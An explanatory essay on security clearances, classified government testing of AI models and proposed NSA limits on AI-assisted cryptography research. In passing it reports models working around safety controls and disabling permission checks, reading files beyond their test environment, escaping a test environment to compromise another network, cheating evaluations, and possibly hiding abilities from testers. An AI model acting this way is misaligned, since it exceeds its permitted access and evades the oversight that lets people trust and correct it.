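Biological weapons could kill as many people as nuclear ones, but companies and outside specialists can test AI models for knowledge of them openly because much of the relevant science is in ordinary journals. The Opus 4.6 system card covers nuclear risk in one paragraph and biological risk in about a dozen pages, which include the tasks, thresholds and scores. On one virology task from outside testing groups, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 against a threshold of 0.8, slightly worse than its predecessor. The split between open biological assessments and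 nuclear ones that depend on secrets isn't complete, because CAISI also tested the model's biology knowledge with national-security experts.

Secrets matter much less for the danger that worries many outside safety researchers most, that an AI system might pursue goals its makers didn't intend, deceive them, or escape their control. Evidence about this danger comes from how models behave, what happens inside them and how developers train them. Anthropic ran its own behavioural tests on Opus 4.6, and the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs also tested it. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in the company's own work and found that, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety controls or launched helpers with permission checks disabled. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed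 to reach. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low.

A Q clearance would not have added to any of these findings. Researchers who study deception usually lack access to unreleased models, training records and logs of internal use. Companies hold these, and no government clearance obliges a company to share them.

There are exceptions, and they will probably become more common. Salem reports that after the Pentagon dispute, the chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, said his company would deploy models on the Pentagon's classified network. If a model deceives its users there, the logs that prove it will presumably be classified. Intelligence agencies might also learn that a foreign laboratory had lost control of a system and kept quiet about it. In both cases, the theory of what went wrong would still come from open research, but a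 theorist without a clearance might never hear about the failure.

### Does secrecy make the assessments worse?

Even when an assessment needs secrets, secrecy makes its mistakes harder to catch. Tests of AI models are easy to get wrong. A question may be ambiguous, an answer key may contain a mistake, or the testers may give up before finding the prompt that works. Outsiders often notice such problems, but few people can object when a small cleared group writes the test, runs it and marks the results.

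Anthropic's biological tests come with published details that outsiders can't see for NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan an attack. Two rated it on a par with a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero out of four, so readers can trust the average less. Anthropic also concedes that its automated test of evading DNA screening may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that wouldn't, and it plans to drop the test. Outsiders wouldn't know if three NNSA scientists had disagreed as sharply about Claude, or if their marking scheme had a similar flaw.

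Defenders of classified testing reply that the government can release its findings with the sensitive parts removed. For example, Anthropic could build a working safeguard from the NNSA's list of indicators without learning why each item was there. Officials could also warn a company that a model had given an unacceptable answer without saying which one.

Cleaned findings are easier to act on than to check. A company can install a filter on the government's word, but "high-level metrics" don't let anyone discover that the government has made a mistake. Anyone relying on cleaned findings must also trust whoever cleaned them, and an administration in a public feud with a company has an obvious motive to make that company's model look dangerous. A second, independent team with clearances could mark the answers again without seeing the original scores. That would catch some errors, though people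 who trained in the same laboratories may miss the same things.

The NNSA could probably publish more than it does without revealing a weapon design. Outsiders could judge whether the testing was serious if they knew the number of questions, the number of markers and how often the markers disagreed. Publishing scores is riskier, because hostile governments could learn from a bad score which model to steal. A reassuring score would do little harm, but if the agency published only those, people would soon infer that any score it withheld was bad.

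## Why few outside AI safety researchers hold clearances

Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI safety researchers who hold security clearances, and the government may not have one either. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), a report by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), examines how quickly Washington could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. Its interviews indicated that the government has no comprehensive database of cleared AI security specialists, and that agencies often don't know what technical skills other agencies have. The common view that few outside safety researchers hold clearances is therefore a fairly safe inference from the rules and from where these researchers work.

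LawAI interviewed current and former officials who deal with AI policy and national security, consulted experts outside government and searched public documents. These methods are better for learning how the rules work in practice than for measuring how often anything happens. Many of LawAI's findings about clearances rest on one or several unnamed experts, and it considered only US citizens.

The report also describes some imaginary crises. In one, a classified Pentagon system that assesses military threats raises the alert level for two task forces in the Indo-Pacific. It supports its assessment with forged satellite data and bypasses review by human analysts. To find out why, the Pentagon would want people who study deception in AI models, some of whom work at nonprofits. Three invented researchers, Anjali, Tom and Ruth, could all help, but none could start this month.

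### Anjali, an Indian citizen at a nonprofit

Only US citizens can get security clearances, and a green card doesn't change that, according to *Gaining a Limited Access Authorization*, a page from the law firm Tully Legal. Anjali, for example, moved from India to California in 2020 and has had a green card since March 2024, but she is not eligible for a clearance.

The Pentagon could instead request a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) for her. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, an LAA is not a clearance. It goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project, and ends with it. According to DCSA's 2020 page *Security Assurances for Cleared Individuals and Facilities*, the office that wants her must write a letter of justification that describes her unusual expertise, limits her access to a specific contract, and gives a compelling reason for not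 employing a US citizen who has a clearance or could get one. A senior official responsible for the contract must endorse the letter. Even then, she could not see information supplied by another government without that government's written consent.

The words "or could get one" make the letter hard to write. Even if every American with Anjali's skills lacks a clearance and would need months to get one, a citizen with an interim clearance might well start sooner than she could, because a Pentagon checklist reproduced on the website ATO Pathways allows no interim access while an LAA is pending. Investigators would also have to examine her past ten years, four of which she spent in India. And since the failing system analyses intelligence, much of the material she needed would probably be Top Secret, which no LAA covers.

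Anjali's best remedy is to become a citizen. Permanent residents can generally apply after five years, so she could apply in 2029 and would be unlikely to hold a Top Secret clearance before 2030. When she sought the clearance, adjudicators would consider her relatives in India. Until she is cleared, the Pentagon could ask her to reproduce the failure in an unclassified model. That might be quite useful, but she would have only the description officials felt able to give her.

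Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, but it's unclear how many lack the citizenship needed for a clearance. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas, both of whom can get clearances. Company-level figures are not public.

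The estimate may also be inaccurate for safety researchers at nonprofits. LawAI thinks these researchers may be more likely to be US citizens than those at large technology companies, partly because small organisations are less able to sponsor visas. If so, citizenship explains less of why few of them hold clearances than people often assume.

Nationality can also affect access to unclassified AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to let any foreign person use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but Just Security warns that it could impose similar controls on future models from any company. A narrower rule that exempted American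 users could also stop Anjali's unclassified research.

### Tom, a citizen with recent drug use and foreign friends

Tom is 29, American, and lives in San Francisco. Until 12 September 2026 he smoked marijuana most weekends, which California allows, and he took psilocybin twice last spring. He shares a house with a doctoral student from China, and most of his close colleagues are foreign citizens.

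If he were still using drugs, he could not be cleared. LawAI points to a federal statute that forbids agencies to clear an active unlawful user and allows no waiver. Recent changes to marijuana law don't help applicants. In April the Justice Department (2026) moved federally approved marijuana products and those under a state medical licence from Schedule I, the strictest legal category for drugs, to Schedule III. The law firm Arnold & Porter's note *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants?* (2026) explains that this has no practical effect on clearances because the adjudicative guidelines cover drugs in all five schedules. Medical use therefore still counts against an applicant. Moving the rest of marijuana to Schedule III would make no difference for the same reason. That proposal was awaiting a judge's decision in November, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling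 Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026).

Past drug use is easier to excuse than current use, and the guidelines set no fixed period of abstinence. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others may disregard use from several years ago. Use within a year of applying is often disqualifying. Some agencies grant waivers to people they badly need, apparently without consistent standards even within a single agency. Under a 2021 memo from the Director of National Intelligence, earlier marijuana use is relevant but not decisive. The Pentagon's hearings office, DOHA, quotes that memo in a 2026 ruling.

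Tom can improve his chances by staying off drugs, admitting what he took, and signing a statement that he won't use them again and accepts that he would lose the clearance if he did. He should probably also wait before applying. If he applied a full year after he stopped and his case took the average time for a contractor, he would have a Top Secret clearance in May 2028.

Applying too early could delay him further. In one contractor's case, where drug use was the only issue, the Pentagon set out its concerns in August 2025. Administrative judge Borgstrom (2026) denied access 218 days later, in March, finding that the applicant, who had no lawyer, had not mitigated those concerns.

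Tom's foreign friends are a separate problem. The guideline on foreign influence covers friends and business associates as well as family, according to Tully Legal's *The Hazards of Being a Global Citizen and Doing Classified Work*. The conditions listed in *Foreign Influence*, a copy of the guideline on a forum for cleared workers, include sharing living quarters with anyone, of any nationality, if the relationship creates a heightened risk of foreign pressure. They also include failing to report an association with a foreign national when required.

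A citizen can work with foreigners and still get a clearance. Adjudicators consider which country is involved, how close the relationship is and whether the applicant has been open about it. A Canadian co-author whom Tom meets at conferences will hardly matter, but his housemate could, particularly if her parents work for the Chinese state. He might have to move house. He would also have to name his close foreign contacts on his questionnaire, which may embarrass him in front of colleagues who never agreed to be listed in a government file.

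We don't know how many researchers fail for Tom's reasons, because the government doesn't appear to publish a regular breakdown of clearance denials by cause. The 98 per cent favourable rate for Pentagon contractor cases covers only people who found a sponsor and applied. It leaves out researchers who read the drug rules and never apply, and those whom a recruiter quietly warns off.

### Ruth, a citizen with a clean record and no sponsor

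Ruth, an AI safety researcher at a grant-funded nonprofit, has never taken an illegal drug and has no close foreign contacts. She would very likely pass the vetting, but she can't apply without a sponsor, and nobody has a reason to sponsor her because her nonprofit does no government work.

Ruth could take a job at an organisation that already does classified work, such as RAND or MITRE. Both run federally funded research centres, which LawAI says typically employ a much higher proportion of cleared citizens than private companies do. The outside AI researchers who hold clearances probably work mostly at such places. Moving to one would give Ruth a sponsor if her new job required access to classified information, but she'd have to give up her present research programme or persuade her new employer to adopt it.

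An agency could also take Ruth on directly. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff from nonprofits and universities, and the lender can keep paying them. Ruth's nonprofit must have employed her for at least 90 days and would need a one-off certification. LawAI found that these loans typically take three to six months to arrange, and sometimes a year. Independent researchers can't use this route because they have no organisation to lend them. An agency can instead appoint them or Ruth as consultants, provided they don't do the work of its regular employees.

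All these arrangements depend on an official knowing that Ruth exists. LawAI's experts described federal hiring teams as often understaffed, and the group doubts that hiring managers know enough to judge AI specialists quickly. Standard hiring filters favour advanced degrees and long résumés, so they can miss independent researchers who have done good work with only a bachelor's degree.

Anjali and Tom would need a sponsor too. Lack of sponsorship probably keeps more outside safety researchers from getting clearances than drug use or foreign contacts do, because it stops them before anyone looks at their history. LawAI gives no figures that would settle this.

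### Shares in AI companies

Suppose the Pentagon does find Ruth and wants to appoint her as a consultant. She worked at an AI company until 2023 and still owns shares in it, and her husband works there now. Either fact could keep her off the case, though neither is likely to hurt her clearance much.

As a consultant, Ruth would be a federal employee. Federal criminal law bars employees from participating personally and substantially in a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, those of a spouse, or those of an outside employer. If Ruth's old company built the failing threat system, she may know its models better than anyone else available and still be barred from working on them. Selling her own shares wouldn't be enough, because her husband's shares would still count.

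Conflicts of interest are more common among company staff, whose pay often includes stock. Under federal ethics guidance, the potential conflict begins when an employee receives the stock or options, even if she can't sell them for years. LawAI expects few people would want to sell such holdings to do a few weeks of government service. The conflict rules could also apply to researchers who own no shares, for instance if the government were about to decide whether to hire their nonprofit.

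Agencies can apply lighter ethics rules to people they expect to serve no more than 130 days a year. These people can keep their outside salaries, but the criminal ban still applies unless the agency grants a waiver. A contractor could hire Ruth instead, since the rules for federal employees generally don't cover contractors' staff.

Former employees also may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers interpret this cautiously and warn staff that they won't be able to work on the same matter after they return. On that reading, Ruth could have to end her outside research on the system she examined during her three weeks inside the Pentagon. LawAI suggests the lawyers may be overcautious, but a researcher deciding whether to serve would probably listen to her employer's lawyers.

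### Reasons for not wanting a clearance

Some researchers who could get a clearance might not want one, most obviously because of prepublication review. A safety researcher's influence comes largely from publishing findings that other people can check. Once she has read secret test results, she has to keep track of which of her opinions came from them. An uncleared researcher can speculate in print that a new model could help design a weapon, but a cleared researcher who has seen the government's test of that model may have to keep quiet, and readers may wonder what her silence means.

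Some people accept this restriction. Researchers at RAND, where classified work is routine, publish a good deal on AI security, including how to protect model weights. The restriction is worse for someone who works on a single narrow problem, because most of what she writes will be close to the classified information she has learned.

Distrust of the agencies is another plausible reason. They use AI for surveillance and war, and a researcher who thinks an arms race is the greatest danger may not want to help one side get ahead. She may also fear that officials will cite her involvement as an endorsement of tests she isn't allowed to criticise. The administration's treatment of Anthropic earlier this year probably worried researchers who expect to disagree with it. LawAI also notes that many independent researchers are used to a speed and flexibility that government offices lack.

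It's hard to know how much weight to give any of this, because no survey appears to have asked outside safety researchers whether they would accept a clearance, and those who have never been offered one haven't had to decide.

Officials have made few such offers because the agencies' own AI teams were small and had other priorities. LawAI counted slightly over 20 staff at CAISI, which an interviewee considered the government's leading group for assessing AI. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in a 2024 recruitment drive, but a number of them soon left. Teams this small have little time to supervise outside consultants or argue for their clearances. Most research on deceptive or uncontrollable AI also requires no classified information, so until recently an official would have struggled to name a classified file that a safety researcher needed to read.

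### Why the agencies keep their standards

Adjudicators must resolve doubts against the applicant. The agencies have a good case for being this strict, because a leaked secret can't be recovered, while a rejected applicant can still do unclassified work.

Agencies worry about drug use partly because of addiction and blackmail, but also because, as Arnold & Porter explain, breaking federal law raises doubts about someone's judgement, honesty and ability to protect classified information. Tom broke a law he thought was silly, so an agency may worry that he might also break a secrecy rule he thought was silly. Anyone with a clearance will sooner or later meet a rule that seems that way, and AI safety researchers often have strong views about what the public ought to know.

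Recent hacking attempts make the concern about foreign contacts look more reasonable. In October, the security company Proofpoint reported that China-linked hackers had impersonated former US officials and an Anthropic employee to approach American policy researchers, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*). A clearance would make outside researchers more valuable targets.

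Insiders are also a risk. The Justice Department has accused an OpenAI engineer, arrested in October, of communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family. The engineer allegedly planted a listening device in a company conference room. Clearance checks cover personal ties, so Tom would have to declare his housemate before reading any Secret documents.

The agencies' case is weakest where their practice is inconsistent. If one agency would clear Tom and another wouldn't, on the same facts and under the same guidelines, at least one is misjudging the risk or applying an unpublished rule.

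The citizenship rule is consistent but crude. Anjali will become eligible when she takes her oath, although she will be no more trustworthy than she was the day before. The government sometimes makes finer distinctions. Just Security describes a provision in the arms export rules under which nationality alone does not bar someone from certain defence technology. Companies can instead screen employees for regular travel to countries of concern, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties there. But that screening protects technology that the government has already agreed to let companies share. Officials could reasonably want a stricter test for people who read intelligence reports, especially since they can't easily check an applicant's past in a country whose government won't cooperate.

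### How AI companies decide whom to trust

AI companies have been hiring people whom the national-security agencies already know. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to workforce data from Revelio Labs that Reuters compiled and Ma reported. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Anthropic's 2026 counterintelligence hires outnumber the CAISI staff that LawAI counted in 2025.

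Some of the recruits come from the intelligence agencies. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), an account of *Financial Times* reporting, OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to monitor its own employees in "internal risk" roles. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who used to run cybersecurity at the NSA.

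The companies are hiring mainly to keep spies out, and a former counterintelligence officer may know nothing about deceptive AI. But officials who want to talk to an AI company now often have a former colleague there to call. Few nonprofits could match those salaries. In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing their most advanced models. This assistance may include help with personnel vetting. Ruth's nonprofit has no such model to secure, so it would presumably gain nothing from this.

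The companies have also begun to trust some outside safety researchers with their own secrets. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

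This access is probably worth more than a clearance to someone who studies deception or loss of control, because the companies hold most of the evidence. The publishing terms also seem easier to accept than prepublication review. A company can in principle admit a foreign citizen such as Anjali, unless export controls prevent it.

But access granted by an AI company has no legal force outside the company. It doesn't make anyone eligible for a clearance or provide a government sponsor or a need to know, and DCSA would still have to investigate a METR evaluator like any other applicant. Her access might help her build a reputation with officials who read her reports. But if Anthropic's model failed on a classified Pentagon network, she might still not be allowed to read the logs, even if she knew more about the model than anyone in the building.

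## The NSA's classified AI benchmarks and proposed limits on cryptography research

In 2026, the American government extended its secrecy about AI from the few models that run on classified Pentagon networks to commercial models used by the public. In June, President Trump ordered classified tests of how well these commercial models can attack computer systems. By December, the NSA was considering whether people at AI companies should need a security clearance to do certain kinds of mathematics.

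### The wording of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the tests. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, although its testing body, CAISI, was already evaluating models.

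Their main task was to build "a classified benchmarking process", a standard set of secret tests that measure advanced cyber capabilities. These capabilities presumably include finding flaws in software and using them to break in. The process also sets a threshold, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials. The order doesn't state the threshold or give companies a right to appeal a designation.

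The benchmark doesn't cover deception or loss of control, which many outside safety researchers study. Those researchers would still want to see the scores, because a model that ignores its instructions is much more dangerous if it can also break into computers. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised another organisation's network without being told to. Five Democratic senators, including Gillibrand, Schiff and Warner, cited the incident in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

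Under the voluntary part of the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. Since these partners get the model before the public does, officials may have more than 30 days before a general release. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

Section 3 addresses outside researchers in only one phrase, which directs the three officials to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order doesn't define "researchers" or "appropriate", so "researchers" could include a nonprofit such as METR, or only scientists at government laboratories. The order also doesn't require the agencies to write a version that uncleared researchers could read.

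Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, but it leaves officials free to use other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Gillibrand and colleagues noted that OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 model on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

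The government may have gone further in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime but didn't name the models or the legal authority, so his account is hard to check. If his account is right, a company needs something close to a licence to release a powerful model, despite the denial in section 3.

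### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. The officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

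The Commerce Department had already begun to disclose less. In May it removed without explanation a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to the White House on 26 June. He supported the NSA's work on AI but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, because open findings help other researchers and show businesses which Chinese models are unsafe. Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share classified assessments, but the text is less clear. It gives the director the power to designate models, but the duty to share seems to fall on all three officials.

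Both CAISI evaluations that Budd cited covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released a similar assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and its safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks. Also in July, UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, published a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

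CAISI has also helped outsiders with methods for testing AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the company Scale published DualChem, a test of AI risk in chemistry that it made with the centre. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the centre was seeking public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task. By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

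The same Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The second claim is too strong, because the centre published work between July and November. But it appears to have published no assessment of a new American model since June. The NSA appears not to have released any benchmark scores, sample questions or the number of models it has tested.

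The government benefits from publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models and keeping quiet about American ones, but there is also an innocent explanation for treating them differently. Anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, whereas a company that hands over an unreleased model expects the government to protect its secrets.

Outside researchers have probably learned more from the companies than from the NSA. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations the nonprofit ran in partnership with developers, including ones of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Those evaluations concern how well models can act on their own. They don't reveal how the NSA scored either model or whether its director designated them.

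### The confidential framework of August

On Monday 3 August, the administration announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It didn't disclose the contents, who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it, according to Fortune (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July. Anthropic took part even though Trump had earlier that year ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

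Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a report that the companies wanted to continue A/B testing, in which they compare versions of a model by giving them to different users, without government interference. The White House agreed. The framework also reportedly leaves out open models. This omission is odd because nobody can recall an open model from the computers of people who have downloaded it, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous.

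The five senators wrote to the administration on the day it announced the framework. Their fourth question was whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and, if so, in what capacity and under what legal authority. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No public answer appears to exist.

The White House still had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, 28 groups ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They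 also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies would put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

The groups were right to treat the framework and the test questions differently. Campus Technology points out that an attacker could use the questions to improve their own system, and a developer could also train a model to pass them. Neither could gain much from knowing which agency runs the tests, how long it has, and how a company can challenge the result. If outsiders could see those rules, they could at least judge whether the government treats Anthropic and its competitors alike.

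### Thirty days of access, eight months of vetting

Suppose an agency sponsors Ruth, the invented safety researcher with a clean record, for a Top Secret clearance on 5 January 2027. On the same day, a company gives the government access to a new model. The 30 days end on 4 February. If Ruth's case takes the average time for a contractor, she gets her clearance on 5 September.

The 90 days in the earlier draft would have ended on 5 April, still five months too soon for her. Even if the government met its 75-day target for the full process, she would get her clearance on 21 March. An interim clearance might come after about three weeks and leave her nine days with the model. But it might not cover the material, since the order doesn't specify the benchmark's classification level.

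A month seems long enough for the testing itself. CAISI finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 just 22 days after its release. But anyone who will help with a covered model must normally hold a clearance before the company hands it over.

Ruth's wait would be less of a problem for later models, because she could use the same clearance. The government could have started early for this reason, but the order contains nothing about clearing outside experts or speeding up clearances. It does require the government's personnel office to expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists. If an agency had sponsored one of them on the day Trump signed the order, the clearance would have taken until 31 January 2027 in an average case.

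The NSA may not notice that it lacks people like Ruth, because it has many cleared staff who know how to break into computers. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency able to red-team the best models. But a hacker may not notice when a model is gaming the test. In July, UK AISI reported that frontier models had cheated during its evaluations. If a model hid its ability to attack networks, the NSA could set the right threshold and still wrongly place the model below it. Researchers who study deception would be more likely to catch this, but few of them have clearances.

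### The proposed rules on cryptography

Cryptography protects information with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding two huge prime numbers from their product. Someone who could do this quickly could read the private messages of banks, governments and ordinary internet users.

AI companies began making progress on such problems faster than they expected. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about this in private conversations that started in the summer. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

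In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies called the weaknesses mathematical and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They didn't publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

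The NSA had warned the public three days earlier. It advised people who run national-security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the federal standards for those methods, which use different mathematics.

Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was also weighing restrictions on the research itself. Its story, which ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They described three proposals:

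- People in the AI industry would need an American security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-assisted code-breaking.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The same sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's research had been paused since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

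Accounts of the pauses differ. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all the companies had complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. That would be much milder than a complete halt. Membership of the team would also be a form of trusted standing, which the NSA could presumably influence.

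The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but it includes the argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more content. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when".

The NSA has shared these proposals with AI companies, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they would become formal requirements, which agency would police them, how widely they would apply or how anyone would enforce a clearance requirement. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) repeated these uncertainties the next day. The reported wording covers people in the AI industry, so it may not cover a university mathematician who pays to use a commercial model, but the limits on customers would apply to her. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are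 already strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

### A clearance to do research

A mathematician without a clearance can't read classified information, but she can normally study cryptography, discuss it with colleagues and publish her findings. Under the reported proposal, she would need the government's approval before researching cryptographic questions that nobody has yet answered.

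The existing clearance system isn't designed to cover private cryptography research, because sponsorship depends on work with classified information, and a Google employee who attacks a public algorithm with a Google model doesn't use any. To cover such work, the government would have to bring it under a classified contract, take control of the results in some other way, or write a new rule. The obvious precedent is the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed a comparable law for code-breaking.

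The proposal would also shut out most foreign researchers, since only American citizens can get clearances. AI companies, which employ experts from all over the world, would have to seek exemptions or keep the work for their American staff. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

American officials have tried to control cryptography before. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting could break the arms export rules. The researchers gave their talks anyway. The following year, the government used a law on secret inventions to bar two people seeking patents on encryption devices from discussing their inventions, but it soon withdrew both orders after public protests.

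The NSA then tried voluntary cooperation. In the early 1980s, some researchers agreed to send it their papers before publication but kept the final decision on whether to publish. This was probably the closest precedent for the "first look" the agency now wants, although a compulsory version would be much stronger.

During the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued on free-speech grounds. An appeals court panel sided with him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, before those judges ruled. According to Geo News, a clearance requirement for AI-assisted code-breaking would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since those controls.

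No company has yet gone to court over the pauses. If one rejected the new rules, it could make an argument like Bernstein's, and the government would probably reply that a working attack on the world's encryption is more dangerous than a program that protects messages.

### Would secrecy protect anyone?

The NSA has good reason to want attack methods kept quiet for a while. Hostile governments already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, as the agency noted in a warning quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. If a company published a method today, those governments could use it on everything they have stored and on every system that hasn't yet switched to new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch and now hope to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and water companies will presumably need longer.

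Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work. That risk would justify strict security around existing results, but it is a weaker reason to stop looking for new ones. The companies say they have restricted access to their results.

Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until its owner has fixed it. The proposed rules would go further by letting the government choose who may search for flaws. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and said that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

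The reported delay from the pause gives his objection some weight. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the lead. This is only a rough guide, because a country can be behind in AI generally but ahead in code-breaking, where its intelligence agencies may have secret results.

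The pause also comes at a bad time for defenders, who are being urged to switch quickly to post-quantum algorithms. Cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and these algorithms have had less of that testing. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that the NSA's advice surprised him, and noted that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. If they have a flaw that AI could find, American companies would do better to find it before everyone has switched. A rule that stopped research into breaking the old algorithms but encouraged it for the new ones might avoid much of this harm, but nobody has reported whether the NSA's proposals make that distinction.

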